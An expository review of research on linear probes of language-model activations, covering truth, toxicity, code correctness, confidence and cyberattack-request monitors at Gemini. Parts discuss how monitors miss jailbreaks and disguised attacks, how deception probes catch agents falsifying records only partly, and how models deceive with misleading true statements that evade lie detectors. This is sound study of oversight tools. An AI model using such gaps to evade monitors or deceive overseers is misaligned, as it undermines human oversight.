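Removing the features specific to the probe cut the toxicity score by 60 per cent but never changed the next token, while removing those specific to the output changed the next token every time and barely changed the score. Palit and colleagues conclude that the model represents concepts and produces text through separable mechanisms. The mechanisms are less clearly separated for truthfulness. In Llama 3.2 1B, a smaller model, the toxicity results were similar, but removing the features specific to the truthfulness probe did not change the truthfulness score.

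The experiment can't show that Gemma doesn't use its toxicity direction, partly because of how it selects the features. The first group excludes, by definition, every feature that had contributed much to the next token, so it is unsurprising that removing this group didn't change the token. Removing the features that had contributed much to both the toxicity score and the next token reduced the score even further and changed the next token in 38 per cent of cases, so some of the features that produce the score also affect the output.

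The measure of output is also coarse, because it treats a token as unchanged as long as it remains the most probable one, even if its probability falls from 90 per cent to 40 per cent. Elazar and colleagues compared the whole distribution over words before and after removal, which would have revealed such a shift.

The other reading is that Gemma uses toxicity for something besides predicting the next token. Later positions can read the activation through attention, so the information might influence the tone of a reply several sentences on, or whether the model objects to a request. Palit and colleagues give the example of a harassment report that quotes an insult and continues in neutral language. Gemma doesn't need to express much toxicity to continue the report, but it would need information about the toxicity to answer a user who then asked whether the quotation was offensive. Marks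 and Tegmark created a similar need by asking for a verdict of TRUE or FALSE. The corresponding test for toxicity would be to have Gemma judge the quotation before and after removing the same features. Unchanged verdicts would be much better evidence that the model doesn't use them.

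## Whether a probe that detects is enough, and how it holds on new data

Someone who wants to stop a chatbot from helping with cyberattacks may not care whether the model uses the probe's direction. For this purpose, a probe is a detector that takes little compute. It can respond to the concept, to something that accompanies it, or to both, as long as it catches requests for help with attacks and seldom flags harmless ones.

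That condition is hard to meet because deployed models receive inputs unlike those in any training set. The claim that a direction represents a concept has to meet it too, since a direction that represents truth should separate true statements from false ones whatever their topic, grammar or context. Both views therefore depend on transfer, which is how well a probe performs on a kind of data it was not trained on.

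### Probes as monitors

The main argument for monitoring with probes is their low cost. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* points out that having a second language model of similar size read every request could double the cost of a service, while a probe uses activations the first model already computes. Google DeepMind developed probes to detect cyberattack requests in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash, and these cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as asking a language model to classify the same prompts. The work informed the probes Google DeepMind now runs in Gemini.

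The researchers trained most of the probes on short prompts and conversations, then tested them on several harder kinds of input. Some prompts hid the request among hundreds of thousands of tokens of code. Some conversations became malicious only gradually. Other attacks used known jailbreaks, which are rewordings that get around a model's safeguards. In the final set, Gemini 2.5 Pro had disguised each attack as part of a story. The first column of figures below gives false alarms on long harmless prompts, and the others give the share of attacks missed.

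| Classifier | False alarms, long prompts | Short attacks | Long prompts | Gradual attacks | Jailbreaks | Disguised attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean over tokens | 0.5% | 13.7% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 70.5% | 47.6% |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 13.6% | 11.4% | 1.7% | 5.4% | 3.0% | 14.2% |
| Attention probe | 0.0% | 10.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% | 2.4% | 43.4% |
| Attention probe with short windows | 1.2% | 8.6% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 2.4% | 42.5% |
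| Gemini 2.5 Flash with a prompt | 0.7% | 8.6% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 8.7% | 20.7% |

The ordinary linear probe missed nearly every attack in long prompts because it averages its scores over all tokens. If a harmful request has 100 tokens that score 10, and the other 899,900 tokens score −1, the mean is −0.999. The probe in the second row learns its weights the same way but computes a moving average along the prompt and outputs the highest value. It found almost all the long attacks but raised far more false alarms, including on 75 per cent of harmless conversations about security, because a long text has many chances to produce a high score. Much of the ordinary probe's failure on long prompts therefore came from how it combined its scores rather than from its direction.

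The DeepMind researchers chose the probe with short windows for further tests. This probe passes each activation through a small neural network and reports the highest weighted average over any ten consecutive tokens. Training an attention probe on long prompts also worked, missing only 1.3 per cent of long attacks, but made training 22 times as expensive. Neither change solved the problem of disguised attacks. The researchers also combined the probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which checked only the 8 per cent of requests where the probe was unsure. Together they made fewer errors than either did alone, although the margins of error are wide.

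The best of these detectors are nonlinear, so they have no single weight vector that could represent "cyberattack". This doesn't matter on the practical view, but it means their success isn't evidence about whether directions represent concepts.

A linear probe can also separate two groups well on average but miss many cases when its threshold is set to keep false alarms low. *AgentDecept* (2026) tests probes for deception on records of AI agents based on Gemini. The researchers replayed these records through another model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and probed its activations for signs that the agent had falsified something. The probe's AUROC was 0.979. With a threshold that flagged 2 per cent of neutral turns, it caught 56.8 per cent of the records with falsification. At 1 per cent, which may still be too many false alarms if deception is rare, it caught only 18.9 per cent.

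The activations also came from a model reading the record, not from the one that had acted, so the probe may have detected signs of falsification in the text rather than an intention to deceive. A monitor can use either signal, but only the second would be evidence about the deceiving model's own representations.

### Why truth probes failed on negated statements

Truth is the most thoroughly studied case of transfer. In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell trained a small neural network on a language model's activations and reported that it could tell true statements from false ones with high accuracy. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) tested this classifier and contrast-consistent search, which needs no truth labels. They used LLaMA 30B, according to the accompanying post *Still no lie detector for LLMs*. They found that both methods "fail to generalize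 in very basic ways".

Azaria and Mitchell trained their classifier only on affirmative statements, and it failed on statements containing "not". Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that it had learned a feature that correlates with truth in the training data but not elsewhere. That feature may have been whether the two things a statement names belong together, as they do in "Paris is in France" but not in "Paris is in Japan". A probe that detected only this would get every affirmative statement right and every negated one wrong.

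Marks and Tegmark then showed that probes trained on both kinds of statement transfer much better. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explain why. They describe the activation for a statement about a given topic as

h ≈ μ + τ t_G + τp t_P,

where μ is the average activation for that set of statements, τ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The vector t_G is a general truth direction, which points from false to true in both kinds of statement. The vector t_P points from false to true in affirmative statements and from true to false in negated ones. Since τp is +1 exactly when the two things named belong together, t_P could simply be a direction for association.

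The gap between true and false is 2(t_G + t_P) for affirmative statements and 2(t_G − t_P) for negated ones. A difference in means computed from affirmative statements alone therefore points along t_G + t_P. How well it separates negated statements depends on the dot product

(t_G + t_P)·(t_G − t_P) = |t_G|² − |t_P|².

If t_G and t_P are equally long, the probe cannot separate the averages of the true and false negated statements. If t_P is longer, the probe gives the false ones a higher average score than the true ones. Training on equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements cancels t_P and leaves t_G.

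Bürger and colleagues estimated both vectors from statements on six topics, mainly using a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters. The direction t_G separated true from false statements, both affirmative and negated, with an AUROC of 0.98. On topics left out of training, t_P had an AUROC close to 1 for affirmative statements and close to 0 for negated ones, as the formula predicts. Adding German translations, or statements containing "and" or "or", revealed no third direction of comparable importance. Similar planes appeared in models from the Gemma, Llama 2 and Mistral families.

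A truth probe can also use information outside the plane. After Bürger and colleagues removed the plane from the activations, a new probe could still separate true and false statements about cities, but it failed on other topics. A probe trained on one topic can therefore mix the general direction with clues that work only for that topic, which is why the researchers balanced the topics in their training data.

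They also tested whether probes trained on plain statements would detect lies in role-plays. In one, an estate agent who has to sell a house with termites tells the buyer there are no pests. Their own method projects each activation onto t_G and onto a direction for negation, then fits a logistic regression to the two resulting numbers. The second number allows the classifier to use different thresholds for affirmative and negated statements.

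| Method | New topics | Role-plays |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 94.6% | 79% |
| General direction plus negation | 93.9% | 93.8% |
| Difference in means | 92.2% | 90.5% |
| Contrast-consistent search | 84.8% | 73% |

Logistic regression was the most accurate probe on new topics, but its accuracy was about 16 points lower on the role-plays, while the difference in means lost less than two points. This fits the distinction between filters and patterns, because a filter also corrects for other variation in its training data, and the role-plays vary in different ways. Someone who chose a probe by its accuracy on new topics would have picked one that transferred badly to the role-plays. However, the test was small and fairly easy. One of the researchers sorted 208 replies by hand, and the accuracies cover only the 104 that were clearly honest or clearly lies.

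Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, suspect that the model rather than the probe causes the failure on negation. They trained four kinds of probe on affirmative statements and tested them on the negated versions in eight Llama models. The probes failed on all six topics in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 models, but succeeded on four in Llama 3.1 8B and on all six in the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 70B. In that last model, the kind of probe hardly mattered. In the formula, the general direction may be longer relative to t_P for more capable models.

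The evidence for this is weaker than the counts make it look, because Bao and colleagues count any AUROC above 0.5 as success, so even a nearly useless probe with an AUROC of 0.55 would pass. Their control is more convincing. On one topic, probes on a randomly initialised Llama 3.1 8B had AUROCs between 0.50 and 0.58, while probes on the trained model reached 1.0. Probes fitted to simple statements in the trained model also transferred to statements joined by "and" or "or", though on three topics they did worse with "or". Bao and colleagues report that the probes also transferred to question answering, and suggest using them to filter out answers that are probably wrong.

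### Statements that are neither true nor false

All these probes were trained on statements that were either true or false. A deployed probe will also have to score questions, commands, and claims the model has no information about. Its training data don't constrain its scores on such text.

Suppose the average activation is (1, 0) for true statements, (−1, 0) for false ones, and (0.8, 2) for statements about things the model doesn't know. The direction (1, 0) separates true from false perfectly, but it gives the unknown statements an average score of 0.8, so the probe classifies them as true. A probe that separates true statements from an equal mixture of false and unknown ones needs a different direction. The average of that mixture is (−0.1, 1), so the difference in means is (1.1, −1), which is 42 degrees from the first direction. Along this new direction, true statements score 1.1 on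 average, false ones −1.1 and unknown ones −1.12.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, tested this on 16 open-weights models with statements about cities, medicines and word meanings. For the third class, which they call "neither", they invented names, as in "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate", so no model can have learned anything about these places.

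True–false probes often confidently classified invented statements as true or false, even when Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad let them abstain if neither label, or both, seemed plausible. A single direction with two thresholds would be enough to separate these statements if they fell halfway between true and false. Probes trained with "neither" as a third class, including an ordinary support vector machine on the last token, did much better, so most of the improvement seems to come from the extra class.

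A probe's results also depend on which token it is applied to. "The city of Riga is in Latvia" can't be judged true or false until the last word, but some probes confidently classified "the", "city" and "of". Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad's method learns which tokens are informative, and it transferred best between the three subjects. Bürger and colleagues' method transferred poorly between them, although steering along its direction changed the models' output almost as much as steering along the direction from Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad's method. A direction can therefore affect the output without being a reliable detector.

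Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad also found that the direction separating "true" from everything else is not the opposite of the direction separating "false" from everything else. They conclude that models don't represent truth and falsehood as two ends of one axis. In the example above, the two directions have a cosine similarity of −0.34, even though the true and false averages lie on a single line. With a difference in means, the cosine would be −1 whenever the "neither" average also lay on that line, so the result may show only that "neither" lies off the axis. It is also unclear what "neither" means in this experiment, because a probe could recognise made-up names without detecting that the model lacks knowledge. The researchers acknowledge that invented names still need checking against more natural examples.

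### Correct and incorrect programs

Matched pairs are supposed to help a probe find the intended concept by removing other differences. In *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues (2026) made nearly identical pairs by introducing one small error into a correct program, such as changing a + b to a − b. They kept only the altered programs that failed the original program's tests, then computed the difference in means between correct and altered programs in four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

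They compared this with a direction fitted to correct solutions and independent failed attempts by a language model, which can differ in structure, style and variable names. In the main test, the direction had to rank one correct program above three incorrect attempts, so guessing would succeed 25 per cent of the time.

| Test | Trained on altered programs | Trained on independent attempts |
|---|---|---|
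| BigCodeBench, new altered programs | 83.3% | – |
| BigCodeBench, independent attempts | 19.6% | 56.7% |
| HumanEval, new altered programs | 71.6% | – |
| HumanEval, independent attempts | 47.6% | 52.8% |

On BigCodeBench, a set of tasks that use external software libraries, the direction recognised new altered programs well but did worse than guessing on independent attempts. The poor result was partly due to the choice of layer, since choosing it on the benchmark's own programs raised the score from 19.6 to 32.9 per cent. But even at its best layer the direction reached only 36.8 per cent, compared with 61.6 per cent for the direction fitted to independent attempts. Adding versions of the faulty programs with the same error but different variable names made no difference.

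Ribeiro and colleagues conclude that telling a program from an altered copy is different from judging an independent attempt. An edit may leave a program looking slightly odd, whereas a language model's own mistakes can look natural. Matched pairs can therefore give a contrast much narrower than the concept the researcher had in mind.

The best place to read the activation also depended on the dataset. With one common set-up, averaging over the program's tokens gave 71 to 77 per cent on BigCodeBench, while the last token gave 48 to 54 per cent. On HumanEval, which has simpler tasks, the last token did better, with 65 to 75 per cent compared with 50 to 64 per cent for averaging.

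### Directions that reverse during a conversation

A probe can also classify the same statement differently when only the preceding text changes. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Gemma 3 27B yes-or-no questions with each answer filled in. They trained a logistic regression to tell factual from non-factual answers. For each question, they then subtracted the wrong answer's score from the right answer's, and summed these differences to get a margin.

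If h_+ and h_− are the activations for the right and wrong answers, each question contributes w·(h_+ − h_−) to the margin. Anything the conversation adds equally to both activations cancels, so a negative margin means that the gap between right and wrong answers has reversed along w.

This happened when the user announced that it was "opposite day" and the conversation included a few deliberately wrong answers. The probe might have learned which answer the model is supposed to give, normally the factually correct one. Lampinen and colleagues therefore retrained it on questions asked both normally and on opposite day, so that its direction had to work in both cases.

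The new direction also reversed, but only for some questions. In one conversation the model discusses its own consciousness, and in another it praises the spiritual power of chakras and finally describes itself as a god. After these conversations, the margin became negative for questions about the conversation's topic but stayed positive for general questions, such as whether sound travels through a vacuum. Gemma's answers changed similarly. It answered 77.8 per cent of the chakra questions correctly at the start and none after the conversation, while its accuracy on general questions fell only from 99 to 95 per cent.

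The general questions are an important control, because if long conversations merely pushed activations outside the range in which the probe works, the probe should also have done worse on those questions. Replaying text from other sources caused the same reversal, so it didn't depend on Gemma having written the conversation. A science-fiction story about a civilisation inside the sun changed the margins very little. When Gemma argued both sides of whether it was conscious, the margin swung back and forth with the side it was playing. Lampinen and colleagues therefore think that the representation follows the role the model is playing, and that the model's knowledge need not have changed.

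The experiment covered only a few conversations and measured the activations after the answer had appeared, so it doesn't show that the direction produces Gemma's answers. In separate experiments, steering before the answer sometimes had opposite effects at different points in a conversation. The reversals were weaker in the 12-billion-parameter Gemma and almost absent in the 4-billion-parameter one.

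### What a failed transfer means

A probe can fail on new data for three main reasons. Its direction may be wrong, such as one that mixes truth with association. The direction may represent a real concept that is narrower than its label suggests, such as "someone has altered this program". Or the model may represent the same concept differently in a new context.

Retraining a probe on the old and new data together can help decide the question only if the retrained probe is then tested on a third kind of data, because success on the first two proves little. Let d_1 be the step from false to true in the old data and d_2 the step in the new data. A weight vector w has the right sign for both if w·d_1 and w·d_2 are positive. Such a vector exists unless d_1 and d_2 point in exactly opposite directions. With thousands of coordinates, one weight vector can usually have the right sign for many different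 steps, even if they have nothing in common. The direction trained on affirmative and negated statements passed a test on new kinds of data when it worked on statements with "and" or "or" and on German statements, which supports the view that the first probe had found the wrong direction. The direction trained with opposite day failed on the conversations.

Testing whether a probe has learned a narrower concept requires varying that concept separately from the label. For code, one could edit a correct program without breaking it. Ribeiro and colleagues produced such programs by accident and discarded them because they passed the tests. The direction should give such programs low scores if it detects edits and high scores if it responds to errors.

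Lie detectors need the same kind of test, because the label "lie" covers several things. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) describes training probes on replies in which a model, told to deceive, gets a statement wrong that it otherwise gets right. The same probes are then scored on three other settings from the same benchmark to see whether they detect lying in general. Even a probe that passed might miss deception that involves no lies. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, found that some models reliably deceive with misleading statements that are not false. For example, a seller asked whether a car has been in an accident could truthfully reply that it has just passed its inspection, and a perfect truth probe would classify that reply as true.

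The reversals in conversation are harder to interpret, because a fixed direction for "what the current role treats as fact" would produce the same margins as a truth direction that moves. One could separate these explanations by training a new probe to find the factual answer within several conversations where the role contradicts the facts, then testing it both on similar conversations about other topics and on ordinary questions with no prior conversation.

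| New probe in other conversations | New probe on ordinary questions | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Works | Works | A fixed truth direction exists, and the first probe had found something else |
| Works | Fails | The representation of truth moves with the context |
| Fails | Works or fails | No common direction for truth in these conversations |

The result would also matter to someone who only wants a monitor. If a fixed direction exists, training the probe on better data could find it. If the representation changes with context, the monitor needs different weights for different contexts, or some way to identify the current context.

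## Whether the probe's score measures confidence

A probe can classify new data accurately just by putting most examples on the correct side of a threshold. Treating its score as confidence also requires the size of the score to be meaningful. Suppose a probe for French gives a text a score of 2, which the sigmoid converts to 88 per cent. This could be the probability that the text is French, the language model's certainty that it is, or a measure of how much French the text contains.

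| Reading | What 88 per cent would mean | What the reading assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Label probability | Of all texts with this score, 88 per cent are French | The score has the right scale, and French is as common in the new texts as in the training set |
| Model certainty | The model itself treats the text as very probably French | The score follows a state of the model that also affects its answers |
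| Amount | Most of the text is French | The score rises with the share of French, not with how obvious the French is |

### Calibration and the length of the weight vector

A probe is calibrated if its probabilities match the observed frequencies, so that about 88 per cent of the texts it rates at 88 per cent are French. A high AUROC doesn't guarantee this, because it depends only on the order of the scores. Tripling every score leaves the AUROC unchanged but raises a probability of 73 per cent to 95. A calibrated probe can still be useless. If 30 per cent of texts are French, a probe that gives every text a probability of 30 per cent is calibrated but can't distinguish French texts from others.

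Logistic regression gives roughly calibrated probabilities when it has many more examples than coordinates and the true log-odds are linear, as they are for two Gaussian groups with the same covariance. Probes on language models often have so few examples that a linear boundary separates the training classes perfectly. Only the regularization penalty then stops the weights from growing without limit, so the penalty determines how close the probe's probabilities get to 0 or 1.

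A probe with one coordinate shows how large this effect can be. Put one positive training example at 1 and one negative example at −1. The bias is zero by symmetry, and training minimises

ln(1 + e^(−w)) + λw²/2,

where λ is the strength of the penalty. The minimum lies where λw = 1/(1 + e^w).

| Penalty λ | Weight w | Probability at the positive example | Probability for a new activation at 0.5 |
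|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 60% | 55% |
| 0.1 | 1.6 | 84% | 69% |
| 0.01 | 3.4 | 97% | 84% |
| 0.001 | 5.2 | 99.5% | 93% |
| 0 | no limit | tends to 100% | tends to 100% |

All these probes have the same boundary and rank new activations in the same order. They therefore have the same accuracy on held-out examples, so a researcher could not use it to choose between them, even though one gives the new activation a score of 55 per cent and another gives it 93 per cent.

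Classifiers without fitted weights have the same problem. *The Confidence Manifold* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines a confidence score for whether an answer is correct. The formula is equivalent to σ(d_i − d_c), where d_i is the activation's distance from the average incorrect answer and d_c is its distance from the average correct one. If d_i is 2 and d_c is 1, the confidence is 73 per cent. Making every activation twice as long would double both distances and raise the confidence to 88 per cent, although nothing about the answer would have changed.

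Platt scaling is the usual way to calibrate a probe's score s. It fits two numbers, A and B, on held-out labelled examples so that σ(As + B) matches the label frequencies among them. If A is positive, the order of the scores stays the same. The result is a sound label probability for data like the held-out examples, but it doesn't measure the model's certainty, since one could calibrate a probe on a network with random weights in the same way.

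### Base rates

Calibration also fails when the concept becomes rarer or more common. Researchers often train probes on equal numbers of positive and negative examples, whereas a monitor for cyberattacks may see one attack in a hundred prompts or far fewer. By Bayes' rule, the log-odds of the label are the sum of two terms:

ln(frequency of this activation among positives / frequency among negatives) + ln(share of positives / share of negatives).

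In a balanced training set the second term is ln 1 = 0, so a score of 2 comes entirely from the first term and corresponds to a probability of 88 per cent. If only 1 per cent of cases are positive, the second term is ln(0.01/0.99) ≈ −4.6. The corrected score, 2 − 4.6 = −2.6, corresponds to a probability of about 7 per cent.

Counting cases gives the same answer. An activation with a score of 2 is e² ≈ 7.4 times as common among positives as among negatives. If 100 of 10,000 prompts are attacks, and 7.4 per cent of the attacks and 1 per cent of the harmless prompts have this score, then about 7 attacks and 99 harmless prompts have it. An alarm at this score is therefore right about 7 times in 106.

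The correction changes only the bias. At this base rate, an uncorrected score of 4.6 means an attack is 50 per cent likely, and a score of 6.6 means it is 88 per cent likely. Giving the rarer class extra weight during training has the same effect as balancing the examples, so it needs the same kind of correction.

The correction requires knowing the base rate, which is hard for something like deception. It also requires that positives and negatives each look as they did in training and that only their proportions have changed. That condition failed for the truth probes that gave false negated statements higher scores than true ones. Changing the bias can't fix those probes, because it doesn't change the order in which they rank examples.

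### A theory in which the score is a log-probability

If a model's activations already contained correct log-probabilities for concepts, a probe could read its score off the model instead of getting it from the labels. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Component Analysis*, argue that this is approximately the case at the last layer. They treat concepts such as tense and sentiment as hidden variables z_1, z_2 and so on, which produce both the text so far, x, and the next token. Given the concepts, the earlier text provides no further information about that token. They also assume that the model predicts the next token as well as anything could. The activation is then approximately

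h ≈ A [log p(z_1 | x), log p(z_2 | x), …] + c,

where the list has one entry for each value of each concept, A is a fixed matrix and c is a fixed vector.

The derivation starts from the log-odds between two tokens, which are linear in h at the last layer. In this theory, those log-odds depend on the text only through the probabilities of the concepts. Liu and colleagues rewrite them as a weighted sum of the log-probabilities of all combinations of concepts, plus terms that are constant or vanish. Each pair of tokens gives one linear equation for h, and one can solve for h if there are as many independent equations as h has coordinates.

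This argument requires three conditions. The unembedding vectors must differ in enough directions for the equations to have a unique solution. The text must leave almost no uncertainty about the concepts, so that the probability of a combination of concepts can be split into a separate probability for each one. Any two tokens must imply nearly the same probabilities for the concepts. Liu and colleagues then conclude that, for pairs of texts that differ in a single yes-or-no concept, a linear probe can recover the probability of that concept given the text.

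The theorem's second condition excludes the cases in which confidence matters most, such as a text that makes a concept only 60 per cent probable. The condition on tokens is also hard to accept. The difference it allows shrinks to zero as the uncertainty does, yet "king" and "queen" imply opposite values for gender. Liu and colleagues defend the condition by arguing that each token is associated with only a few concepts, but a difference in one concept is enough to violate it.

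Even if all the conditions held, the theorem would show only that suitable weights exist. Liu and colleagues also conclude that the activations in such pairs are linearly separable, in which case the penalty determines the length of the weight vector. The fitted weights could therefore have the right direction but the wrong length, which would put the score on the wrong scale.

Liu and colleagues' experiments don't show whether a probe's score measures confidence. They fitted logistic regressions for 27 concepts, such as male to female and English to French, and used the scores as estimates of the log-probabilities. They then compared these scores with the features found by their unsupervised method. The best version reached correlations of about 0.70 to 0.80, compared with 0.60 to 0.70 for sparse autoencoders. Because the probe scores served as the standard, the experiment couldn't test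 whether they were right, and correlation doesn't measure whether scores have the right scale. The theory supports reading a score as a label probability under ideal conditions, but Liu and colleagues acknowledge that these may not hold exactly in real data.

### Predicting whether the model will be right

To test whether the score measures the model's confidence, we need something to compare it with. One candidate is whether the model's answers are correct, since a model that can judge its own knowledge should be more confident in the answers it gets right. Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) tested this in *No Answer Needed*, using activations from before the model began its answer. They gave trivia questions to six open-weights models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, stored the activation at the last token of each question, and then marked the model's answer. Their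 direction is the difference between the mean activation for questions the model went on to answer correctly and the mean for those it got wrong. A question's score is the position of its activation along this direction, measured from the midpoint between the two means. They did not apply a sigmoid, so the score can be used to rank questions but is not a probability.

They compared the direction with the confidence the model stated when asked for a number from 0 to 100, and with a classifier whose only input was a separate model's embedding of the question's text. These are the AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B, with the direction and the text classifier both trained only on trivia.

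| Test questions | Direction | Stated confidence | Question text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.826 | 0.580 | 0.759 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.708 | 0.594 | 0.583 |
| Countries of cities | 0.880 | 0.694 | 0.672 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.770 | 0.665 | 0.568 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.835 | 0.913 | 0.449 |
| Mathematical word problems | 0.499 | 0.598 | 0.573 |

On new trivia questions, the text classifier did better than the direction in the other five models. Much of what looks like self-knowledge can therefore come from question difficulty, which a text classifier can also estimate. But the direction transferred better than the classifier to birth years and cities in all six models, so the activations contain some information about the model's abilities that the classifier had not learned.

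The probe's score may reflect the model's familiarity with the people and places in the question. Among the birth years that Mistral 7B got right, those of Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein had the highest scores. But A. A. Milne, who wrote *Winnie-the-Pooh*, also scored very high, and the model got his birth year wrong by ten years. Familiarity would also explain why the probe failed on word problems, where the AUROC stayed between 0.50 and 0.60 in all six models. A problem about selling clips to friends contains no unfamiliar names, and whether the model solves it depends on the calculation. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues suggest instead that recalling facts and doing arithmetic involve separate internal checks, but their results don't distinguish between these explanations.

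The best evidence that the score follows the model's certainty comes from questions that some models answered with phrases such as "I don't know", although the prompt demanded a specific format. These questions scored even lower than those the models answered wrongly, so the score is related to what the model does and not just to whether it is right. However, Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues counted "I don't know" as a wrong answer when they computed the direction, so the direction already points partly away from such questions. A cleaner test would leave these questions out of the calculation and then check their scores.

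### Correct answers and confident outputs

Cho and colleagues read the activation later, after an answer. They supplied correct and incorrect answers to questions from TruthfulQA, which covers common misconceptions, and trained a logistic regression on the activations to tell the two apart. Because the model did not write these answers, the score shows whether the activations distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones, not how confident the model is in its own answers. Across 11 models, the AUROC ranged from 0.80 in the smallest GPT-2 to 0.97 in Llama 3.2 3B.

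For four of the models, Cho and colleagues also tested measures that use only the output. P(True) is the probability the model assigns, when asked, to the answer being true. Token entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible tokens. Semantic entropy measures how much several generated answers differ in meaning.

| Model | P(True) | Token entropy | Semantic entropy | Probe |
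|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.44 | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.80 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.45 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.84 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.92 |
| Qwen2 7B | 0.64 | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.94 |

The output measures, at 0.44 to 0.64, are not much better than guessing. But this gap is specific to questions about misconceptions. On three ordinary sets of questions, P(True) in Qwen2 7B reached 0.93 to 0.95, about the same as a classifier based on distances to the average correct and incorrect answers (0.91 to 0.97). So Cho and colleagues don't claim that internal measures are better in general.

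The TruthfulQA result is evidence against reading the probe's score as the certainty expressed in the model's answers. When an answer confidently repeats a misconception, a probe trained on the true labels learns to score it low, and the better the probe does this, the less its score matches the expressed certainty.

The model may have a more accurate judgement that it doesn't express. Steering provides some evidence for this. Moving Qwen2 7B's activations along the probe's weight vector lowered its error rate on TruthfulQA from 56 to 52 per cent, and moving them the opposite way raised the rate to 61 per cent. Random directions had almost no effect. The transfer results are weaker evidence. Probes trained only on TruthfulQA averaged between 0.39 and 0.66 on the three ordinary sets, where a probe that had found a general judgement of truth should also have worked. Training on several datasets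 together raised these averages to between 0.73 and 0.91 in the five instruction-tuned models, so there may be a more general direction that the first probes missed.

### How much of the score is output confidence

A probe can outperform an output measure and still get much of its signal from the same source. Carmichael (2026), in *Architecture Determines Observability in Transformers*, measured this overlap for a different target. The probes predicted the model's loss on each token of Wikipedia text, where loss is the negative log of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. In GPT-2, the rank correlation between probe score and loss was 0.549.

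Carmichael then controlled for output confidence, meaning the highest probability the model gave to any token, and for the length of the activation. This removes from both the probe score and the loss whatever the controls predict, then correlates what is left. With a single control, the result is

(r_sl − r_sc r_lc) / √((1 − r_sc²)(1 − r_lc²)),

where r_sl is the correlation between score and loss, and r_sc and r_lc are their correlations with the control. If score and loss each had a correlation of 0.6 with low confidence, for example, a raw correlation of 0.55 would fall to 0.19/0.64 ≈ 0.30.

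In GPT-2, controlling for output confidence reduced the correlation from 0.549 to 0.283, and also controlling for the length of the activation reduced it only to 0.282. Across 13 models from six families, the two controls together removed an average of 57.7 per cent of the raw correlation. A large overlap with output confidence is expected when the target is the loss, because the loss equals −log of the output confidence whenever the model's most probable token is the one that actually follows.

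The signal that remains after the controls can still be useful. Carmichael applied probes trained on Wikipedia to question answering and used them to flag a fifth of the cases. In seven of nine combinations of model and task, the probes caught errors that output confidence had missed, amounting to 10.9 to 13.4 per cent of all errors. However, little signal remains in some models. The correlation after controls was only 0.091 in Llama 3.2 3B, while it was 2.9 times as large in a Qwen 2.5 model of the same size.

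The 57.7 per cent figure doesn't apply to the probes that Cho and colleagues trained. On TruthfulQA, output confidence hardly predicts which answers are correct, so r_lc (with correctness in place of loss) is close to zero and the control has little to remove. On the ordinary questions, P(True) and the distance-based classifier have similar AUROCs, but they could share nearly all their information or be right about different questions. Applying Carmichael's control to those questions, with correctness as the target, would show which is the case.

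The overlap between the probe's score and the model's output confidence supports the claim that the score measures the model's certainty. It does not help someone who wants to catch errors, because output confidence is available without a probe. The rest of the score predicts losses that output confidence does not, so it better fits the reading of the score as a label probability.

### How much of the concept a text contains

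Researchers who use probes to measure texts often want to know how much a text discusses a topic. A company's report might mention the environment in one sentence or in fifty, and a yes-or-no label treats both reports alike. In *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations*, Hazenoot, Ren and Zohrehvand (2026) trained probes on sentences from company reports and news articles. Experts had labelled the sentences for environmental, social and governance matters, but the labels record only whether a sentence concerns the topic.

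To test whether the probe's score tracks how much of a text concerns the topic, they built ten-sentence paragraphs with k sentences on the topic, for k from 0 to 10. They made 30 paragraphs for each k and calculated the rank correlation between the probe's log-odds and k in four models. They did this once with activations averaged over all tokens, and once with whichever method of combining tokens had detected the topic most accurately in single sentences for that model and topic. That method was usually taking the last token or the maximum of each coordinate.

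| Probe | Correlation with k | Without paragraphs where k is 0 or 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Average over tokens | 0.82–0.93 | 0.76–0.91 |
| Best method for detection | 0.61–0.89 | 0.50–0.83 |

Scores rose with k in every case, even among paragraphs that all mixed the topic with other material. The average over tokens measured the amount of the topic better than the best detection method did in ten of the twelve combinations of model and topic. It tied in one, where it was itself the best detection method.

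Arithmetic explains much of the success of averaging. Because the probe is linear, its score for the average activation is the average of its token scores. Suppose tokens in sentences on the topic score 3 on average and all others score −1. If the sentences are equally long and don't affect one another's scores, a paragraph with k such sentences out of ten scores −1 + 0.4k, which rises steadily with k. If the maximum is used instead of the average, one sentence with very strong activations can determine most of the result.

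In the same example, a paragraph with three environmental sentences scores 0.2, which the sigmoid converts to 55 per cent, and one with six scores 1.4, or 80 per cent. The scores are reasonable measures of how much environmental material each paragraph contains, but the percentages are wrong as probabilities that the topic is present, because both paragraphs certainly contain some.

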